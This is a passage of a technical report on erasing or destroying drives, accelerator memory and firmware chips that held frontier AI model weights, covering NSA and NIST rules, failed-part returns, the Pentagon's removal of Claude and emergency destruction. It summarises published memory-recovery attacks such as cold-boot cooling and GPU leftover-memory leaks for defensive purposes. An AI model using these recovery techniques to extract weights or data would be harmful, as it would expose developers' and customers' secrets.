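Cost is the most obvious reason to reuse drives instead of destroying them. Replacing all 1,600 drives would cost $1.6 million, which is a small sum for the developer. But the host owns the drives and gains nothing from protecting someone else's model, so the argument about cost is partly about who should pay.

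Waste is harder to judge, because weight understates the loss. The site's 1,600 drives weigh about 256 kilograms in total, assuming 700 grams for a hard disk and 100 for a cache drive, which is less than one fully loaded AI rack. But making flash chips takes a lot of energy, and recyclers can't recover a working chip from mixed dust. Chandramouli and Hibbard add that destruction deprives other organisations of storage they could have used.

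The security argument depends on which failures are more likely. Supporters of reuse rely on purge commands that a host can test on a few drives. Opponents reply that the host still has to trust the manufacturer for the rest. They can also point to poor practice. Connolly cites a Blancco survey in which over 30% of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year. A third of those leaks, affecting about one enterprise in ten, were caused by redeploying drives or devices that still held data. Blancco sells erasure software, and its survey doesn't show that purge commands fail, since many of those enterprises may never have run one.

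Destruction can also fail if a worker degausses a flash drive, which doesn't erase it, or uses a shredder that lets chips through, or if a contractor sells drives instead of destroying them. In 2022, Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm agreed to pay $35 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges. It had hired a moving company with no experience of data destruction to decommission thousands of drives and servers, and some of the equipment ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on it. Purging the drives before they left the building would have protected the customers despite the contractor's failure.

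According to Connolly, the final NIST text allows organisations to purge and reuse drives internally at every level of sensitivity, but recommends destroying drives with highly sensitive data before the drives leave the organisation's control. That suits model weights well, since a thief can get a drive sold at auction much more easily than one in a guarded building.

A host that wants to sell its drives could also purge them and lock them up for two or three years first. By then, the model will probably be worth much less to a thief, so a faulty erasure would do less harm. But the drives will also have lost much of their resale value, and someone has to guard them in the meantime, so waiting makes sense mainly for a host that already has a staffed secure store. Waiting doesn't help with any government or personal data on the same drives, which may still be sensitive long after the model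 is obsolete.

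## Clearing accelerator memory

After grinding up its last drive, the hypothetical site still has 720 accelerators, each of which held at least an eighth of the weights while the model ran. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents without power, so a host rarely needs to destroy it. How careful the host has to be depends on who gets the hardware next. If another program will use the same accelerator, the host only has to stop that program from reading the model's leftover data. If a whole server is moving to a new owner or another network, its new operators can load their own firmware and open the case. If a board is leaving the site permanently, a laboratory can take it apart and read every chip on it, including small ones that keep data without power.

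### Between one user and the next

When a program finishes, the driver (the software that manages the accelerator for the operating system) marks the program's memory as free, which doesn't change its contents. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) describes an experiment on GPUs of the time in which one program filled GPU memory with a known sequence of numbers and ended. A second program reserved the same amount of memory, ran the same code and copied out the whole sequence. If it reserved a different amount, it got only part of the sequence.

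Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) recovered data that Google Chrome, Adobe Reader, GIMP and Matlab had left in GPU memory after closing. The method, described in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, required no administrator rights, and the researchers warned that it could also work on cloud platforms.

In tests, resetting a GPU did not always clear its memory. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) summarises the tests, in which Maurice and colleagues put a recognisable string in GPU memory, reset the machine in various ways and searched for the string. After a software restart or a GPU reset, the string was still there unless error correction was on. Error correction, which repairs flipped bits, overwrote the memory as a side effect. A hard reset, which cuts the power, erased the string whether or not error correction was on.

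These findings are old, and vendors have since added deliberate erasure. NVIDIA's published driver code includes a routine that overwrites memory after a program releases it. In the confidential-computing mode introduced with NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, firmware also wipes accelerator memory during the reset that begins or ends a protected session. The wipe matters because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, data in accelerator memory is unencrypted during computation. The host therefore can't clear the weights by destroying a key.

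A driver that clears the main memory can still miss smaller memories on the chip. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports a leak from local memory, a small, fast working area in the GPU's computing cores. One program could reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user by repeatedly reading the data left there. The leak affected some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not NVIDIA's.

The obvious fix is to clear local memory after each kernel (a single GPU job). *LeftoverLocals* warns against using a separate kernel to do this, because an attacker's kernel can get into the queue between the two. The GPU has to do the calculation and the clearing as one uninterrupted step. Apple and Qualcomm released fixes for some products, and AMD announced a mode, off by default, that clears leftover data between programs. A host with AMD accelerators should check that this mode is on, because an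 up-to-date driver may not be enough.

Weights pass through local memory on their way into a calculation, so a program that can read this memory could in principle collect them piece by piece. The simplest protection is not to share accelerators, which is little burden for a host because a frontier model fills whole accelerators anyway. The main remaining risk comes when the model stops and other work begins on the same accelerator.

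The host can overwrite the accelerator's memory. At 8 terabytes a second, about the speed of the memory in NVIDIA's newest Blackwell accelerators, writing zeros to 288 gigabytes takes about 0.04 seconds. Unlike flash drives, DRAM has no wear levelling, so the zeros replace the weights in the same cells. However, the accelerator may have swapped a few faulty rows of memory for spares, and overwriting would miss the old rows. The host should also clear the server's main memory, where a setting like vLLM's sleep mode can leave a copy of the weights.

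A host can test its procedure by filling the memory with a known pattern, clearing it and searching for the pattern. According to the 2018 survey, CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, shows only part of the memory, so a search through CUDA that finds nothing doesn't prove that all the memory was cleared.

### The one-hour rule

Cutting the power clears accelerator memory regardless of the server's software, whereas overwriting relies on software and firmware that the last administrator may have altered and the next owner may replace.

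NSA accepts power removal as sanitization for DRAM, SRAM and volatile FPGAs. SRAM is the faster memory in a processor's caches. An FPGA (field programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, and a volatile one has to reload its configuration every time it starts. NSA says in the main text of its 2026 manual that sanitization happens within 60 minutes of removing the power. Its reference sheet gives one hour as a minimum, which is the safer version to follow.

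The hour starts only when the equipment has no power from any source, including backup batteries. Switching a server off is not enough, because a plugged-in server keeps some circuits running on standby. NSA also tells staff to hold down the power button after unplugging the equipment, to drain the capacitors before they open it. Many AI racks feed their servers from shared power shelves, which may have their own batteries or large capacitors, so the surest method is to pull each server out of the rack.

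NSA does not name HBM or AI accelerators, so applying the rule to them is an inference, though a strong one. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor, and the charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. HBM works the same way. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes measurements on 36 chips of an older generation, HBM2, including a test that consisted entirely of refresh commands. The accelerator's caches and registers are SRAM or similar circuits, which also lose their contents without power. A classified site should still ask its security office to confirm this reading in writing before it releases anything.

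Staff should shut each server down normally before unplugging it. Otherwise, a storage controller like the one in Dell's XE8545 may save its cache to flash, creating a new copy of the cached data.

The rule costs far less than destroying drives. Staff can pull all 180 servers on the same day, and many can sit through the hour at the same time. If an accelerator earns $3 an hour, an extra hour of downtime for the whole site costs $2,160. The rule matters most when a server is going somewhere less secure. When Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, anything left in memory went to a better-guarded place, but a server moving the other way could expose it.

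### How quickly the data fades

An hour is far longer than DRAM normally keeps its contents. *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018) reports that a DRAM cell without refresh loses its data in milliseconds to seconds, while a flash cell takes days to years to lose its data. Retention time varies a lot between DRAM cells, even within one chip. Most cells keep their data much longer than the 32 or 64 milliseconds that typically pass between refreshes, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023).

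*Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiments. A computer's main memory kept its contents for several seconds after a power cut at room temperature, even when removed from the motherboard. That was long enough to copy the memory and find encryption keys in it.

Memory chips lose data more slowly when they are cold. Chips that the team chilled to about −50°C with upside-down cans of compressed air usually lost fewer than 1% of their bits in 10 minutes without power. Chips in liquid nitrogen, at −196°C, lost only 0.17% in an hour. A thief who cooled a memory module that way would still have nearly all its data at the end of NSA's waiting period.

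Ordinary cold weather is much less of a problem. By a common rule of thumb, DRAM keeps its data about twice as long for every 10°C of cooling. Memory that took a minute to fade at 20°C would take 16 minutes in a truck at −20°C, and a little over two hours at −50°C. A one-hour wait therefore leaves a wide margin unless somebody cools the hardware on purpose. The host can prevent deliberate cooling by keeping the servers in a guarded room at normal temperature until the hour is up.

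There seem to be no comparable published measurements for HBM after a power cut. Some indirect evidence suggests that it behaves like other DRAM. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023) cites a study that estimates the temperature of HBM2 from its retention errors, a method that would work only if heat made the cells leak faster. HBM is also already hot when power is cut, because it sits beside a high-power processor, and this heat should speed up the loss of data.

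HBM is also harder to steal while it still holds data. A thief can unplug an ordinary memory module and put it in another computer, but HBM stacks sit inside the accelerator's package, joined to the chip by thousands of tiny connections. An attacker would probably find it easier to cut the power for an instant, restart the accelerator with different software and read whatever data remained. *CODIC* (2021) assumes that an attacker can keep the interruption as short as they like, and proposes memory chips that erase themselves whenever power returns. Firmware that wipes HBM at start-up has much the same effect, provided the attacker can't replace the firmware. Because data may survive a brief interruption, a quick power cycle is a poor substitute for the full hour.

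Laboratory attacks on the processor itself are more unusual. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes using techniques such as laser imaging to read data that persists in on-chip memory in extreme cold, without running any code on the chip. It contrasts this with earlier attacks that exploit ageing. A transistor that holds the same value for months changes slightly, and the change can reveal the value even after someone has erased it. An encryption key that stays in one place is more exposed to this than weights, which constantly pass through on-chip memory. Weights do stay in place in HBM, but HBM is a type of DRAM, which stores bits in capacitors, and the ageing attacks that *Chypothermia* describes rely on SRAM and flip-flops (circuits that hold one bit each).

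### Small chips that keep data

Firmware chips stay on a board when it leaves the building, and an hour without power does not erase them. Manufacturers list these chips in statements of volatility. BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product*, for a server board, lists a 64-megabyte chip for the start-up software, another of the same size for the management controller, and 128 bytes of memory for the clock and system settings. BCM marks all three as holding no user data. The settings memory is SRAM, but BCM calls it non-volatile, presumably because a small battery keeps it powered. NSA's instruction to remove batteries covers parts like this.

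Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* also lists CPLDs, which are small programmable logic chips, and e-fuses, which store a few bits that a manufacturer sets permanently. Supermicro marks those on its power board as holding no user data either. It says to erase them with a programmer, a device that writes directly to a chip.

Accelerator boards have similar parts. The HGX H100 board carries eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of HBM each, according to NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*. Dell's support article *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* shows that the board also has its own firmware components. Dell's management software can list these components only while the server is on, so staff should record them before cutting the power.

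According to NVIDIA's certificate of volatility for Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots, switching off the power clears the module's 128 gigabytes of main memory, but a 64-megabyte flash chip keeps the start-up software. This layout is probably typical, although Jetson Thor is not a data-centre product.

"No user data" means that the customer's normal operations don't store anything on the chip, but someone might still be able to put data there. NVIDIA's instructions for erasing the Jetson chip involve logging in to the module with full administrator rights, which would presumably also allow someone to write to the chip. A single 64-megabyte chip could hold only 0.0064% of the weight file. If the hypothetical site had two such chips in each server and one on each accelerator, or 1,080 in total, they could hold 69 gigabytes, about 7% of the weights.

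The management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely even when the server is off, needs more attention. Besides its firmware chip, it may have a few gigabytes of eMMC flash storage. At 8 gigabytes each, the controllers in 180 servers could hold 1.44 terabytes, more than the complete weights file. Weights would not normally be stored there, but a dishonest administrator could use the space to smuggle them out a part at a time.

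| Part | Does an hour without power clear it? | Could weights be there? |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Yes | Yes, whenever the model has run |
| Caches, registers and local memory | Yes | Small pieces in passing |
| Firmware flash | No | Only a tiny piece, if someone put it there |
| CPLDs and e-fuses | No | No practical amount |
| Management controller's storage | No | Possibly gigabytes, if someone put them there |
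| Flash on a network card with its own processor | No | Yes, if software stores or caches files there |

On an unclassified system, the host can reload the firmware chips with the manufacturer's original files and erase or replace the larger storage. At a classified site, NSA's manual requires staff to grind or burn flash memory. The manual lets them separate some devices into parts. For example, they remove the non-volatile memory from a toner-based printer and destroy it under the solid-state rules. Supermicro's statement lists the start-up chip and the management controller's storage as parts of a separate control board, so a host might be able to destroy that inexpensive board and keep the accelerators.

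### Hardware that power removal does not clear

Some types of RAM keep their data without power. NSA lists four for which removing power is not enough: MRAM, which uses magnetism; FeRAM, which uses ferroelectric material; RRAM, which uses changes in electrical resistance; and NVRAM, a general term for non-volatile RAM. Staff have to grind or burn all four. Although MRAM is magnetic, NSA's entry for it doesn't include degaussing.

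As of late 2026, non-volatile RAM such as MRAM is found mostly in small parts in controllers and industrial equipment, and no leading AI accelerator uses it as main memory. An MRAM chip typically holds a gigabit or less, and a gigabit is about 0.0125% of a one-terabyte weight file. The danger is that someone will see "RAM" on a parts list and wrongly assume that an hour without power clears the chip.

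High Bandwidth Flash (HBF) would be a much bigger change because it is meant to store model weights permanently next to the processor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Flash Getting Stacked High-Bandwidth Version* describes a stack of 16 flash dies that takes up the same space as an HBM stack, inside the GPU package. Tom's Hardware's *Sandisk and SK hynix join forces to standardize High Bandwidth Flash memory* gives HBF's capacity as 8 to 16 times that of HBM.

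HBF is not on sale yet. Sandisk and SK hynix published the first specification in August 2026, with stacks of up to 512 gigabytes. According to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*, Google and the chip company Tenstorrent have joined the group behind it, but NVIDIA is not among the named members. StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* (2026) reports that Sandisk has finished designing its first HBF chip. Analysts quoted in TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) expect samples in 2027 and mass production in 2028.

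A site that buys accelerators in 2028 or later may therefore have to treat them like drives. Two full-sized stacks could hold the entire 1-terabyte file, so each of 720 accelerators might hold a complete copy that survives a power cut. Staff couldn't remove the flash as they can a drive, so under NSA's present rules they would have to destroy the whole package, including the processor and the HBM. Before buying such hardware, a host should ask whether the flash encrypts all its data and whether it has a purge command that also erases its spare capacity.

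The weights can also be built into the chip's circuits. Taalas, a Toronto company, "etches a model's weights into the wiring of a chip", according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026). Its first chip, the HC1, has no HBM and runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta (heise, *AI inference cast in silicon*). Customers can adjust the model with LoRA adapters, small sets of changes that the chip applies on top of the fixed weights (Kaitchup, *Taalas HC1*). Cutting the power may clear an adapter, but it leaves the model intact.

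AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and add Taalas's technology to its plans for future accelerators. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료* (박, 2026).

A stolen HC1 reveals no secrets, since anyone can download Llama's weights. But Taalas has said it will put a frontier model on its second-generation chip, the HC2. CBINEWS, a Chinese trade outlet, reports in *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) that the HC2 is for models of about 20 billion parameters. At 20 billion parameters per chip, the hypothetical trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips.

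A host can't erase chips like these, and a thief with the full set could run the model. Breaking a chip prevents that but leaves parts of the pattern in the pieces. NSA's general rule for solid-state parts, including read-only memory, allows burning above 500°C. Copper, the usual metal for wiring in advanced chips, melts at 1,085°C, so a furnace that satisfies the rule might leave the wiring readable. Grinding looks safer because each piece holds so little of the model. If a chip held 20 billion parameters in 800 square millimetres, a 2-millimetre square would contain about 100 million of them, or 0.01% of the trillion-parameter model.

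Copies of the weights would also exist outside the host's building, in the chip designer's files and in the masks that the factory uses to print the circuits. CBINEWS reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, so a thief at the factory would know which masks to take. Rejected chips may also hold readable weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard say in their July 2025 draft that they don't try to forecast future storage media, so for now a developer has to cover these copies in its contracts.

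### Destroying a board or releasing it

At an assumed $40,000 each, replacing all 720 accelerators would cost $28.8 million, 18 times as much as replacing the 1,600 drives. For today's accelerators, the developer would get little extra protection for that money. Destroying a drive guards against a purge command that silently failed, but clearing HBM doesn't depend on a command, because its memory cells lose their data without power. The weights disappear even if the firmware gives false reports or the board no longer works.

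The argument for destruction is mainly about the other chips on the board. A statement of volatility can contain mistakes or leave out a component, and few hosts have the skills to examine a board themselves. Manufacturers have also acknowledged the concern. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) let customers keep failed parts because sensitive data might remain in "system memory". DRAM loses its data quickly without power, so the wording may reflect customers' security policies more than what anyone could recover.

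A developer can reasonably release a current accelerator board from an unclassified system after overwriting its memory, leaving the board without power for an hour and dealing with each non-volatile chip on the list. If the host can't identify a flash chip or determine its size, the developer should remove the chip or keep the board until the manufacturer supplies that information. A developer that wants more protection would do better to buy new management controllers than new accelerators.

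A classified site may destroy the board anyway. To release it, the host would have to remove every flash chip or persuade its security office that the chips never held classified data. A board without its firmware chips won't start until someone fits and programs new ones, which greatly reduces its resale value. Many agencies will probably decide that the remaining value doesn't justify the paperwork.

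## Failed parts, returns and deployments that end early

Hosts can most easily erase drives and clear accelerators properly when a site closes on schedule. But they sometimes have to deal with the weights earlier than planned, because some parts fail in their first month and a customer can drop a model while the servers have years of use left.

### Broken drives and warranty returns

A drive that no longer responds can't run an erase command, but its flash chips may be undamaged. Often only the controller or the power circuit has failed, and a repair shop can replace the faulty part or read the chips directly. Someone could therefore still recover 125 gigabytes of weights from a dead cache drive at the hypothetical site, or the whole file if an administrator ever put it there.

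Under a typical warranty, the manufacturer sends a replacement and charges the customer if the failed drive isn't returned within a set time. The manufacturer may want to study the fault, or repair the drive and resell it. On the way, the drive is handled by couriers, depot staff and perhaps a subcontractor, none of whom the developer has vetted.

The usual solution is media retention, a support contract option that lets the customer keep failed parts and still receive replacements. Dell sells it as Keep Your Hard Drive and HPE as Defective Media Retention. Both also sell broader versions for other parts that can hold data, and NVIDIA has offered retention for its own AI systems. A contract that covers only drives may not let the host keep a failed accelerator board or a network card with flash memory, so the host should compare the contract's list of parts with its own inventory.

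Keeping failed drives is cheap even without such a contract. If 50 drives fail in three years, as in the earlier inventory example, one fails about every three weeks. Replacing all 50 at $1,000 each would cost the host $50,000.

Encryption protects the data on a failed drive if nobody can get the key. A self-encrypting drive that holds its only key can't destroy that key once its controller has failed. If the key is on a separate server, the host can still destroy it there, although IEEE 2883 doesn't count this as cryptographic erase.

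The host still has to store dead drives until it destroys them. NSA's preference for bulk destruction is hard to follow here, because this site would have only about four dead drives every three months. Staff could lock them up and destroy them in a batch with drives from other systems in the building. Waiting longer produces a larger batch and better-mixed debris, but it also keeps drives that hold a current model in storage for longer. Destroying the drives quarterly seems a reasonable compromise.

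### Repairs inside the building

MA-2, the basic maintenance control in NIST's SP 800-53, requires a designated person to approve the removal of any component for off-site repair, and requires the organisation to sanitize it first. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard quote a similar SP 800-53 rule, which requires the organisation to sanitize or destroy media before anyone outside it reuses them. A host can't sanitize a dead flash drive without destroying it, so a site that follows these rules can't return one under warranty.

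Another control, MA-3(3), covers the technician's tools, because a diagnostic program can copy logs or parts of a server's memory to a laptop. The host has to confirm that the laptop holds none of the host's information, sanitize or destroy the laptop, keep it in the building, or get an authorised person to approve an exception. The simplest arrangement is for the site to own the diagnostic laptops and never let them leave.

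MA-5(1) requires a cleared and technically qualified person to supervise technicians who lack the necessary clearance. Before the technicians start, staff must also sanitize the server's volatile memory, remove or disconnect its non-volatile storage, and lock that storage away. At the hypothetical site, that means unplugging the server for an hour and removing nine drives, including the boot drive.

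Cleared technicians make most of this unnecessary, but a manufacturer may have few near the site. The host can instead train its own staff and keep spare parts in the building. It should check the warranty first, because manufacturers often let customers replace drives and power supplies but require their own engineers to replace accelerators.

If an engineer can't find the fault, the manufacturer may ask for the complete server. Before sending it, the host should remove every drive, including the boot drive and any internal USB drive, and check the boards for other flash memory. The host should do the same before returning a leased server, and the lease should let it keep the drives at a price agreed in advance.

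### How many parts fail in a year

Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives an unusually detailed public count of failures in a large group of GPUs. Over 54 days, training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

Running 16,384 accelerators for 54 days is about 2,424 accelerator-years, so the 220 interruptions equal about 9 a year per 100 accelerators. At that rate, the hypothetical site's 720 accelerators would cause about 65 interruptions a year, or five every four weeks.

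Not every interruption leads to a replacement, because a restart clears some faults and an accelerator can often swap a bad row of memory for a spare. If half the interruptions led to a replacement, the site would replace about 33 parts a year. But in NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 servers, one board carries two accelerators and a main processor, so replacing a board because of one fault may also remove a working accelerator. If all 65 interruptions led to a new board, 130 accelerators would leave the racks each year. Meta's rate comes from older hardware under the constant load of training, so the rate may differ at a site that only runs models.

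If uncleared technicians did all 65 repairs, staff would have to remove and lock up drives 585 times a year, and each time they could mislay a drive or put it back in the wrong server. This may be a better reason to use cleared technicians than the risk of theft by a technician.

A failed accelerator poses less risk than a failed drive because its memory clears without power, whether or not the board works. The host should record when staff unplugged the board and keep it for at least an hour before a courier takes it. On an unclassified system, the host can then deal with the small flash chips and return the board. A classified site may have to keep the board. At $40,000 per accelerator, keeping 65 a year would cost $2.6 million if the manufacturer charged full price for unreturned parts, so the host should agree on retention terms before buying the servers.

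Meta attributed only three interruptions to flash drives, but interruptions are a poor measure of drive failures because a cache drive can fail without stopping a model already loaded into accelerator memory. Staff may not notice the failure until the next restart, whereas a nightly check of serial numbers would reveal it within a day.

### Removing a model from servers that stay in use

A customer may also want to remove a model from working hardware, usually because it is upgrading to a new version. A site that upgrades every six months will have held six models after three years, and its drives may contain remnants of all of them.

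Deleting the old file doesn't sanitize the drives, because deletion mostly marks the space as free. The drives may also hold snapshots, crash dumps and fine-tuned copies under other names.

Chandramouli and Hibbard call the data that a host wants to remove the "target data". Here that is the weights, but the host may not know where every copy is. If it can't isolate them, NIST allows it to expand the operation to all the user data on the drive. The host then doesn't have to find the weights, but it loses everything else on the drive, so it has to copy whatever else it needs beforehand.

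Purging the cache drives is fairly easy because they hold only copies of files from shared storage. Staff first have to stop any software that reloads the old model, or a server that restarts could copy it back onto a clean drive. They can then take one rack of 18 servers out of service at a time, purge its 144 cache drives and 18 boot drives, and reinstall the operating system. At one rack a day, all ten racks would take two working weeks.

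Shared storage takes longer to purge because it also holds the customer's other files. If a tenth of the space is free, staff can move the data from 16 of the 160 drives onto the others, purge the 16 emptied drives, put them back and repeat with the next 16. With 20-terabyte hard disks that write 250 megabytes a second, each round would take about 20 hours to move the data and 22 to overwrite the disks. Ten rounds would take about two and a half weeks.

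Staff should move files rather than copy whole drives. Some storage systems rebuild a replaced drive block by block, including blocks marked as free, and this can write pieces of a deleted model onto a clean drive.

The law may require a federal agency to keep some of the other data as records. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise system owners to consult privacy, freedom-of-information and records staff before sanitizing anything, and note that agencies may destroy federal records only under procedures set by statute. If a backup contains both the model and an agency's records, the agency has to erase the model and keep the records, so it is better to leave the weights out of backups from the start.

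The host can avoid most of this work by giving each model its own encrypted volume, with its own key, before the weights arrive. When the deployment ends, the host can destroy that key and leave the rest of the storage alone. This works only if nobody has copied the model outside the volume.

### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's model Claude from its systems. Claude had been the first frontier model on classified government networks, which it reached through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to an October report in the trade publication DefenseScoop (Vincent 2026). Anthropic was the developer, the department was the customer, and Amazon was presumably the host for at least some of the work.

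The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Fortune (2026) reported that on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the military six months to phase out Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the six months were for Anthropic to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

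A more formal order followed on 6 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, says the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (by 2 September).

"Removal" could mean cutting off users, deleting the files or sanitizing the drives. Officials have mostly talked about users. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that work on Maven, a military data system run by Palantir, had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was describing work that now runs on other companies' models, and the old weights could still be on the drives. Scientific American reported that connections to Claude had to be removed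 piece by piece, and that the Defense Department declined to discuss the specifics.

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). 정 says the original plan was to finish by the end of August and puts the delay at about two months, although 5 October is only five weeks later.

None of these accounts mentions erasing the weights, destroying drives or giving Anthropic a record of either. The Pentagon may have done all three under its normal rules for classified equipment. But those rules matter most when a drive leaves the building or changes hands, and a cloud provider would have good reason to keep these servers running for other models. A copy of Claude could then stay on a classified drive until the drive is retired years later.

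Anthropic can't delete such a copy itself and has to rely on others to do it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the company told an appeals court it had no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the lack of access as undisputed. The government version of Claude records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't see them. These facts helped Anthropic argue that it couldn't sabotage a deployed model.

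According to the same order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the department's systems. That would have been a natural time to agree on what should happen to the weights, though the two sides would probably have found it easier to agree in the original contract, before their dispute.

The legal dispute is mostly about other matters. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law, by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny reports. The court was concerned with future versions that Anthropic might change, but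 the old version matters more for the security of the weights because it stays usable for as long as someone has a copy.

According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably take the case. For now the exclusion stands. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could use Claude again, but it would probably want a newer version, so it has little practical reason to keep the old weights. The lawsuit could give it a legal reason to keep them, since parties generally have to preserve relevant evidence.

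A developer can prepare for a dispute like this by putting two deadlines in the contract, one for ending use and a later one for sanitizing or destroying every part that held the weights. The duty to sanitize or destroy those parts should survive the end of the contract, no matter who ends it or why.

### Emergency destruction

Six months is enough time for routine procedures, but sometimes a site has only hours, for example if an armed group is approaching or staff have to evacuate an embassy. The rules for these cases are in CNSSI No. 4004.1, *Destruction and Emergency Protection Procedures for COMSEC and Classified Material*. COMSEC, or communications security, includes the keys and devices that protect government messages. The instruction comes from the committee that sets policy for national security systems, so a commercial host with no classified work would follow it only by choice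 or by contract.

After a fire or flood, guards may be able to secure the building until staff return, so the hardware may not need to be destroyed. Destruction makes sense when staff are likely to lose control of the hardware and can't move it in time.

The main difference from routine work is that staff may not finish. At one drive a minute, a disintegrator could destroy 60 of the hypothetical site's 1,780 drives in the first hour. Staff therefore have to start with whatever protects the most data in the least time:

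1. Destroy the encryption keys, including any on key servers and in backups, and send the fastest purge command to every working drive.
2. Once the drives have finished, cut all power so that main memory and accelerator memory start to clear.
3. Physically destroy drives that hold unencrypted weights, beginning with those likely to have a complete copy, such as the delivery drive and the drives in the staging server.

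A drive without power can't run an erase command, so erasure has to start before staff cut the power. If attackers are minutes away, staff may have to cut the power before slower erasures finish.

The site has to prepare and test the erase commands in advance, and decide who can give the order if nobody can reach headquarters. A single button that erases everything would be fast, but an intruder or an angry employee could use it to shut down the site. Requiring two people to approve the order reduces that risk but adds some delay.

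Weights are easier to give up than most sensitive data because the developer has the original. If staff destroy the weights over a false alarm, the site loses some working time and needs another delivery. The customer's own files may be irreplaceable, so it helps to encrypt the weights under separate keys that staff can destroy early, while they decide what to do about everything else.

Afterwards, staff should check what they destroyed against the inventory and assume the attackers have any missing part. The contract should require the host to tell the developer quickly, as far as secrecy allows, because a single unencrypted drive left behind could hold the whole model.

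## Who certifies destruction and what the certificate shows

Once staff have ground up a drive and mixed the debris, a signed record is the only evidence of what happened to that drive. On a government system, the people who sign normally work for the host or the customer, not the developer. The record's value depends on what the signers checked before signing, and on whether anyone would have noticed if a drive had never reached the grinder.

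### One drive from the rack to the recycler

When a classified site under NSA's rules retires a cache drive, NSA's 2026 manual divides the work into sanitization, administrative declassification and release. A separate document, Policy 6-22 (NSA, 2017), covers the approvals and records. The details here follow the policy's November 2019 text, which a 2023 edition has replaced.

| Step | Who acts | Who approves or checks |
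|---|---|---|
| Removal from the server | A technician | Whoever the site's maintenance rules name |
| Sanitization | The system's security officer, or staff under the officer's supervision | The requester's supervisor, the security officer and the system owner approve it beforehand, and at least two named people verify the result |
| Administrative declassification | The security officer writes the record | The same three officials approve it |
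| Release | Staff hand the remains to a recycler | The security officer gives final authorization |

If a contractor's employee makes the request, a government lead takes the supervisor's place, so a cloud company that runs the site can't approve the destruction by itself. But the person who operated the grinder may be one of the two verifiers, so two people can both destroy the drive and verify its destruction. The security officer can also destroy the drive, approve the work, write the record and authorise the release. The other officials must agree, but the policy doesn't require them to watch, so they may approve without ever seeing the drive.

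After a classified drive is ground up, the debris stays classified until the officials approve administrative declassification, so staff have to guard it as carefully as they guarded the drive. The 2019 policy describes this step as recording information about the sanitization. In the 2026 manual, NSA defines it as the owner's decision, based on risk, to downgrade the remains, so the owner now has to judge the result as well as complete a form. The decision applies only to the remains of that drive, not to other copies of the data.

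The security officer's record has to include the drive's type, manufacturer, model and serial number, the classification of its data, and the procedure. It also names the people who carried out and verified the procedure, and gives the reason for release, the recipient and the approval date. Staff should scan the serial number before they remove any labels.

Under the 2019 policy, NSA must keep control of any device its staff can't sanitize. A site with heat-assisted disks but no furnace would have to store them until it could use a furnace at another controlled facility. NSA also tells its staff to ask the National Cryptologic Museum whether a device has historical value. A developer would presumably object to a museum displaying a drive from an early frontier model with its flash chips intact.

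### Where the developer fits in

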